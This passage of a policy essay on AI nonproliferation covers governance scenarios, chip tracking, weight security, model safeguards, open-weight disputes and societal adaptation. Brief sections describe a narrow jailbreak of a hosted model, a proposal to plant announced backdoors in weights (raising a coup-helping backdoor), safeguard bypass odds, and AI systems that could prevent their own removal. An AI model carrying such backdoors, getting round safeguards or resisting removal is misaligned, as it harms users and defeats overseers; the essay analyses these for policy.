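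Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as medium even under a successful halt, because an authority able to shut down AI projects anywhere could abuse that power. They think a treaty with equal obligations for all countries would be safer than a halt imposed by one country that had won the race.

### Other ways to divide the possibilities

Martin and colleagues, at the research group Convergence Analysis, compared three strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024). Global Moratorium is close to Barnett and Scher's halt, and Strategic Advantage resembles their National Project. Cooperative Development has no exact equivalent in their scenarios, but it resembles the ending to Light-Touch in which countries develop AI together under an agreement.

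Martin and colleagues argue that the choice between cooperation, seeking an advantage and a moratorium depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it is to give AI the right goals. They find that cooperation works best if there is plenty of time and the technical problem is fairly easy. Seeking an advantage becomes more attractive if time is short or the problem is moderately hard, especially if other countries won't cooperate, but this strategy itself creates the most risk. A moratorium may be necessary if the problem is very hard or time is extremely short, though they consider it the least feasible option. The case for a moratorium is therefore strongest when governments have the least time to organise one, which supports Barnett and Scher's advice to build the off switch early.

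Most of these strategies assume that dangerous AI work needs large, visible data centres. In the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls this assumption "Big Compute" and explains why it suits regulators. There are few frontier developers, their clusters are easy to spot, and the amount of training compute roughly indicates a model's abilities before its release.

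Kembery then describes a world in which the assumption fails. In this world, models are small, easy to improve after training and often published, and people can train them on scattered computers without anyone noticing. He calls this the "Proliferation" paradigm, using the word for a state of the technology as well as for growth in the number of actors. He thinks it would have benefits, since people could run cheap models on their own devices without giving private data to a large company.

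This change comes mainly from more efficient training. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every 8.4 months. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At that rate, it would take about 700 of the same chips in five years. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range of 5.3 to 13 months implies anywhere from about 40 to 4,000 chips. Kembery acknowledges that progress might also reach a limit. But the most advanced models could help find better algorithms, which would make it easier for everyone else to follow.

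Such a world would undermine three of Barnett and Scher's scenarios. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to search thousands of ordinary buildings. Saboteurs would have no obvious target. A national project could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead, because others could train a similar model cheaply. Without far more intrusive surveillance, only Light-Touch would remain possible, and Barnett and Scher consider it one of the most dangerous options.

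The frontier still fits the Big Compute description, but capabilities that were new a few years ago increasingly fit Kembery's alternative, as the language model running on cheap television boxes shows. Governments may therefore face both situations at once.

### Where the world stood in late 2026

The world at the end of 2026 was closest to Light-Touch. Private companies led development, people could download models that were months behind the best, and the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September had no penalties. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips, but it had not merged the country's developers into one project.

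The two leading powers also took a few early steps towards cooperation. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

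The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump was objecting to global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

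An incident channel would be useful in any of the four scenarios. It could help a government explain that a runaway system was an accident and not an attack, which matters most if countries are threatening to sabotage each other. But it doesn't let either government check what the other is training, which a halt or a stable standoff would require. The agreement on military decisions might reduce the risk of war, but it doesn't limit how many companies or individuals hold advanced models.

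The leaders also had not agreed on a definition of what they would want to prevent. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not exactly what it meant. Neither a treaty nor a threat of sabotage can work well if the two sides don't know which activities would break the rules.

A different group of countries and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatory countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, as did four research and campaign groups. The list does not include the United States, China,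 Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

The Paris Call therefore has the support of two leading developers, but not of the governments that could compel them or their main competitors. Its signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A company's shutdown mechanism can't stop downloaded copies of its models, and the companies' mechanisms together would work as a worldwide off switch only if somebody had the authority to use them all.

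The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by calling for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", so its signatories did not set out to limit access in general. The Dutch government's copy, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This position is closer to a safer version of Light-Touch than to preparation for a halt.

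Britain was not among the first signatories, but it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could reach the governments missing from the Paris Call, but Trump had rejected global AI rules eleven days before the announcement.

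A halt to frontier training would still need only a few governments at first. Since 2022, about 82% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and China, so an agreement between those two could cover most of it. A halt would be much harder once people could download a model that was good at AI research. If open models stay four to eight months behind the frontier, governments will have about that long to act after such a model first appears there. In 2026 the United States and China took four months to go from discussing guardrails in Beijing to agreeing on a channel for incidents.

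## Tools for limiting the spread, and why they weaken

Governments would have longer to act if dangerous capabilities spread more slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers, but it proposes a separate policy of nonproliferation against terrorists and small rogue states. The policy has three parts. Tracking AI chips makes it harder for newcomers to train a model or run many copies of one. Better security at AI companies prevents the theft of model weights. Safeguards in models hosted for public use stop customers from using those models in an attack.

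### Tracking chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Compute also predicts ability well. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between models' training compute and their scores on standard tests. But as algorithms improve, a given ability requires less compute.

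Under one proposal, sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete rather than secretly resold them.

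Officials could estimate where a chip is by sending it a message from a server at a known location and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. With several servers, officials could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to tell China from Germany, though not always Singapore from Malaysia, which are about a kilometre apart at the nearest point.

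Chips could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their permission, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. An approved list would make it harder for smugglers to build a large cluster out of many small shipments. Manufacturers could add some of these features to existing chips with a software update, but anyone who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the features only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain.

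A company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies if the compute is for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or for companies from Macau or from other countries under an American arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for chips sent to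 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in certain sales to American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than a frontier developer needs, but it does much less to limit the use of existing models. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could still run a few dozen compressed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

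The rule has less force over chips already abroad. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, after which they "face future export restrictions". This threat matters more to an operator that wants new chips than to one content with its old ones. The rule also depends on what exporters know, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent company may escape it.

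Remote access seems to matter a great deal to Chinese developers. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot publishes its weights, so a delay to its models would also delay everyone who downloads them.

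### Guarding weights

Companies can make theft less likely by giving fewer people access to the weights. Suppose 500 employees can copy a model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39%, and it falls to 5% if only 50 employees have access. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends closer monitoring of insiders, tougher background checks, and a programme in which governments warn companies about hackers' methods and about people whom other developers fired as security risks.

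Its most unusual suggestion is that companies announce that they have hidden backdoors in their models' weights. Even if the announcement was a bluff, a thief could never be sure that a stolen model was safe to use. But honest customers might worry too, because they couldn't easily tell whether a backdoor was meant to deter thieves or to make the model secretly help someone stage a coup.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect these measures to stop the strongest states, but they think publishing a model's weights could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it from terrorists, whereas publishing the weights gives terrorists direct access.

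Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation. Three leading American developers reported distillation on an industrial scale in February 2026, according to an article in Just Security. Guarding the weights also keeps an ability from spreading only until somebody else develops it independently.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Providers of hosted models can combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its inputs and outputs. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model if its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Providers can also check customers' identities and monitor how they use the model. Identity checks let a provider relax the limits for people with a legitimate need, such as virologists who study dangerous pathogens.

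Suppose a provider has five safeguards, each of which stops 80% of dangerous requests independently of the others. About one dangerous request in 3,000 gets through, but an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 0.6% per account, and the attacker would need over 100 accounts for a 50% chance of success. Monitoring and identity checks are therefore as important as the model's own refusals. Real safeguards are less independent, because the same disguised request may get past several of them.

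A dispute in June 2026 concerned how much protection is enough. Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to DW, Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

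In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

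In the statement, Anthropic distinguished this kind of narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers inside and outside the company, including UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It had tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and narrow ones of little use, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier company could release a new one.

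Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. There is also a reasonable case for the government's caution, since a list of a program's flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the person who repairs them, and a government that waited for a jailbreak to cause serious harm would act too late. But the order was a poor match for the danger because it excluded people by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept access while a British hospital's security staff lost it. When Anthropic disabled the models, vetted defenders in the United States lost access too.

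The government had removed the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The episode was a bad example of how to decide that a model is unsafe, but it showed one advantage of hosted models. A single letter took two of the world's most capable models out of use, and no government could do that to a model people had already downloaded.

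### Safeguards in published models

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that developers can't rely on any of these safeguards once people run a model on their own machines. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights safely therefore has to leave the dangerous ability out of them.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the score still rose by 48 points with the filtering, compared with 57.5 without it. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

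The effect was probably small because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a large program already has most of the skills needed to exploit one, even if its training data included nothing about attacks. Filtering may work better in biology, where some dangerous tasks depend on specialised facts that a general-purpose model can do without. In either field, people who have the weights can add the missing material with further training. This takes more effort than removing a model's refusals, so filtering may stop casual misuse but not skilled groups.

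### How much time a control buys

All three levers make dangerous capabilities more expensive or harder to get. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, examines what happens to such controls over time. In its framework, each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the expense and difficulty of getting it. As these fall, more actors decide that the capability is worth having. The authorities will tolerate only some of these actors and have to keep the capability from the rest. The number they have to keep out grows every year, and the effort may eventually become more than they can sustain.

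A control can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy or breaks the rules in a new way. Failure isn't inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence some of them. But Sytsma concludes that tools such as export controls and cloud computing restrictions delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, and may not contain it permanently.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of RAND's framework, gives a sense of how much time. Suppose the cost of a capability falls by a factor *f* each year, and a control multiplies the cost by *k*. An actor that could have afforded the capability today must now wait *t* years, until the fall has cancelled out the increase. This happens when *f*^*t* = *k*, so

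*t* = ln *k* / ln *f*.

If the cost falls threefold each year, a control that triples the cost delays the spread by one year. The table lists the delay for other values.

| Control multiplies the cost by | Cost halves each year | Cost falls threefold each year | Cost falls fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Each tenfold increase in cost adds the same delay, so long delays require enormous increases. If the cost falls threefold each year, a control would have to multiply it by almost 60,000 to add ten years of delay.

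Slowing the fall in cost can be more useful than raising the cost once. If the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, an actor with a hundredth of the money it needs can afford the capability after 4.2 years. If secrecy about algorithms slowed the fall to 2.5-fold a year, that actor would have to wait five years, and an actor with a thousandth of the money would be delayed even more.

Sytsma notes that raising the cost of a capability affects the decisions of actors for whom it is marginally worthwhile. Suppose a control raises the cost from $10 million to $30 million. This discourages a criminal group that expects to make $20 million from the capability. It makes no difference to a state that values the capability at $1 billion, or to someone who would not have paid $10 million in the first place. Chip controls may therefore deter a group with modest ambitions but not a government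 that regards AI as essential to its survival.

The cost of enforcement also limits how long it can last. Suppose ten untrusted actors can afford a capability, their number doubles each year, and watching each of them costs $1 million a year. An agency with a budget of $100 million that grows by 10% a year could watch them all for just under four years. Ten times the budget would last nearly eight years. With methods whose total cost grew only with the square root of the number of actors, the original budget would last about nine. Sytsma therefore favours forms of enforcement that remain cheap as the number of actors rises, which might include checks built into every chip but not visits by human inspectors.

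Sytsma would use the time to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs besides AI. This advice depends on costs falling gradually, but sometimes they drop suddenly. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cost of obtaining a model that good fell overnight from the cost of training one to the cost of the servers needed to run it. A chip control that had added a year's delay for people who wanted to train their own model would then add almost none for people who could download one. How long the other controls last depends on what developers publish.

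### What the law can reach

The US government has few legal means to stop anyone from publishing weights. American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of some advanced models, but it exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that officials made this exemption because they judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 chip rule removed the category.

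A new law might also conflict with the right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Courts might treat weights differently, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what they express.

Even a valid law would bind only some developers. The best open models are Chinese, so if the United States had banned its companies from publishing models, the best model a terrorist could download in early December 2026 would have been the same. If China had imposed the ban instead, Raschka's figures imply that the best downloadable model would have been about 12 weeks further behind.

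Congress could ban American websites from hosting Chinese model weights, but copies would remain available elsewhere. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips and large data centres are more promising places to intervene than files that thousands of people already have.

### The dispute over open weights

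Much of the political argument in the United States is about who uses Chinese open models, not whether developers should publish weights at all. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the subject. Their Republican chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. After a House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, phone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. The chairmen write that removing such technology later takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars.

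The committees found that Chinese models were already widely used and that much of this use was hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

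The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company can run a downloaded model on servers that have no connection to China, and can replace it without removing equipment from phone masts. The chairmen's best reply is that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. A business that has built dozens of products on one model would also have to adapt and retest them all before it could switch. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, adds that open models can lead customers to adopt other Chinese technology needed to use them, much as cheap network equipment did in Africa.

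These arguments concern the security of American businesses and their dependence on China, and have little to do with misuse by terrorists or criminals. If DoorDash stopped using a Chinese model, just as many people could still download it.

More than 20 companies opposed a ban on open weights in an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face signed it, and OpenAI joined them a few days later, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The letter compared open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is part of many military systems, and said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying through distillation. Several of these companies have a direct interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who want to run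 open models.

Open-source software is a better comparison for the benefits of open models than for the risks. Programmers can read open code, find a mistake and repair it, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This may well be true for a bank that runs a model on its own servers, but whether publishing the model helps people rob the bank is a separate question.

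Critics also argue that controls drive other countries towards Chinese models. Their main example is the June order. According to another Lawfare article, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

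Sudden restrictions more plausibly speed up the adoption of Chinese models than cause it. The House committees attribute that adoption to the models' low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, which would attract customers even without US controls. The article does not consider the timing of GLM-5.2's release a coincidence, and the order did give Z.ai good publicity and perhaps a reason to hurry. But a model like that takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must already have been close to releasing it.

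This effect could make misuse more likely, which neither side says much about. A foreign customer that switches from an American service to a downloaded model is no longer subject to the service's filters and monitoring. Most such customers are harmless, but whenever an organisation installs a capable model, its staff and anyone who breaks into its servers could use it unobserved. A control on a hosted model therefore reduces overall misuse only if it prevents more than it moves elsewhere.

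R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who must look for an alternative. R Street means this as an objection, but in Sytsma's framework any control only makes a capability harder to get. The issue is then whether the delay justifies the restriction. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but denies that they can determine which country leads in AI. A few months may be enough for someone who wants to repair vulnerable software, but not for someone who wants permanent American dominance.

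People on both sides want better American open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer ones a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for them. Such models could win back businesses that care about reliability and security, but they would do little about attackers, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If the American models were also more capable than the Chinese ones, publishing them would shorten the lag.

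### China's own restrictions

China has encouraged open models but is beginning to worry about them too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Nine days before the speech, however, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

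On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an online service. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the strictest category would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export technologies in the "restricted" category if they followed the rules.

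The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted foreigners' access to two hosted models but left published weights alone. It would let foreigners keep using hosted models but limit what they could run abroad. This approach is better suited to preventing misuse, because a provider can monitor a hosted model and withdraw it. It also keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese companies.

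CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft as a sign that Beijing's longtime support for open models may be shifting. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Beijing has strong reasons to keep allowing some open releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help make up for China's shortage of compute and give its chipmakers models to design for. They expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

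### A narrower limit

Some Western proposals also fall between publishing every model and publishing none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international agreement not to publish models that reach certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. Under this agreement, companies could still publish models that write code or answer customers, so most of the industry's arguments against a general ban do not apply.

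In its position on open weights, Anthropic is most concerned about authoritarian states that use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their people, and calls it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights. The most dangerous one might be a model that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. This is a good argument for chip controls, which can slow a state's training, but it doesn't weaken the case for limiting the publication of virology models, because that limit is meant to stop terrorists who could never train one themselves.

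The limit would still be hard to apply. Somebody would have to test each model before release, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how difficult it is to measure whether AI gives a novice a dangerous skill. Testers would also have to try the further training and better tools that people might add after release, and leave a margin for any they miss.

The limit would also weaken in the way Sytsma describes. It would work as long as every developer able to train such a model obeyed it, and the number of those developers would grow as the cost of training fell. But at first, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of them. Both governments have an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists, and neither would have to give up its own research or its lead in any other field.

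## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability does little good unless somebody uses the time to prepare for it, which is the core of Toner's alternative to nonproliferation. She accepts most of the case for controls, agreeing that AI may soon help people hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep such AI away from people who would misuse it indefinitely.

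### The adaptation buffer

Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of any fixed capability. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. Permanent controls would therefore eventually fail, and what matters is whether defenders are ready when attackers get the capability.

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and develop vaccines that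 work against many strains. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers them only as a sketch.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay when a capability becomes widely available. She favours the current practice, in which companies keep their newest models closed and comparable open models appear months or years later. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Hong and colleagues found that models from summer 2025 gave novices no clear benefit, so defenders may have had more time than the warning implied.

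Early warning and late release allow somewhat different preparations. A hospital that is warned early can train its staff and buy backup generators before a capability exists. Nobody can use the model to search the hospital's software for flaws until the model exists, but a late release leaves time to do so before the model spreads.

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation could also fail against misuse if several threats arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a technique that suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

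She also suspects that the two camps are closer than they sound. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two, which is compatible with her proposal, and worry at least as much about AI escaping control as about terrorists. She sees Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an exception because they want to indefinitely prevent misusable models from spreading.

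### Where adaptation can reduce harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It describes five steps to harm: a developer creates the capability, it reaches users, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls and model safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

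In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails, tricks an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to its designs, and sells them to a foreign state. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that he can't easily reach them (avoidance). It could train them to recognise such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence). It could also keep false documents on its servers, which would make the stolen files less useful to the buyer (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

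The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance prevents half of all attempted attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, expected harm falls by seven-eighths. This reduction does not depend on which model the attacker used or how they got it.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to loss of control, which Toner leaves out. They mean a gradual process in which companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them. Laws could require human approval for important decisions, and regulators could remove harmful systems from positions of power. These measures depend on people still being able to remove a system, so they wouldn't help against one that could prevent its own removal.

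Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and putting them into practice while checking that they work. Knowing about a danger is not enough, they point out, because society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Institutions may struggle even more with AI, because new risks could appear faster than governments can respond to old ones.

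### The case against relying on restriction

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that one breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat the controls. The damage would be greater if society had invested in little else. Enforcement would also have to become more demanding, and a government that began by restricting chips might go on to license models, ban the publication of weights and control what researchers can share.

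Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine, governments left access to computers unrestricted, and companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and distributed repairs faster. For years, automated tools have been finding flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download many of these tools. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

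Free flaw-finding tools are a weaker precedent for the latest AI models. An older tool might find a flaw, but somebody still needed the skill to turn it into an attack. The OpenAI models that took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network did both themselves, so giving everyone such a model removes the need for that skill.

Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. But they expect restriction to gain a few months at most, so they consider investment in resilience more urgent.

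Proponents of resilience concede that governments' record on it has been "underwhelming". In the United States, building resilience requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to help thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. This record weakens the proposal, because the flaws of restriction won't make governments better at building resilience. But it doesn't make restriction last any longer. If governments are slow, they need to begin earlier, and they benefit more from a delay in the spread of dangerous models.

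### Whether defences can be ready in time

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, doubt that society can rely mainly on defence, because some weapons may be far easier to use than to defend against. A contagious engineered disease is the most worrying candidate, since protecting the public might require billions of vaccine doses.

Avoidance is probably the most useful kind of adaptation against such a weapon. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without controlling AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan note. Resilience would then depend partly on restrictions, but these would apply to physical goods, which don't become easier to copy each time a developer publishes a model. These controls could still fail if a few suppliers refused to screen their customers.

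Time is the other difficulty. Vaccine factories and new hospital computer systems can take years to build, but open models trail closed ones by months. Suppose a defence takes *D* months to build, people get a clear warning *W* months before the capability reaches the frontier, and it takes another *L* months to spread. If work starts at the warning, society is exposed for

*D* − *W* − *L*

months. With invented figures of 36 months to build the defence, six months' warning and seven months' spread, the exposure lasts 23 months. If there is a 2% chance of a serious attack in each of those months, the total risk is 37%. Had defenders waited until the capability was widely available, they would have been exposed for 36 months, with a risk of 52%. Another six months of warning or delay would reduce the risk to 29%.

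A buffer can therefore be valuable even if it is much too short to complete a defence, but only if people start work when the buffer begins. The calculation also assumes a single threat. If a new dangerous capability appeared every year and each defence took three years, governments would always be working on about three defences at once.

### Seven months with Claude Mythos Preview

The best real test of the idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before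 attackers had anything similar. In early June it added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

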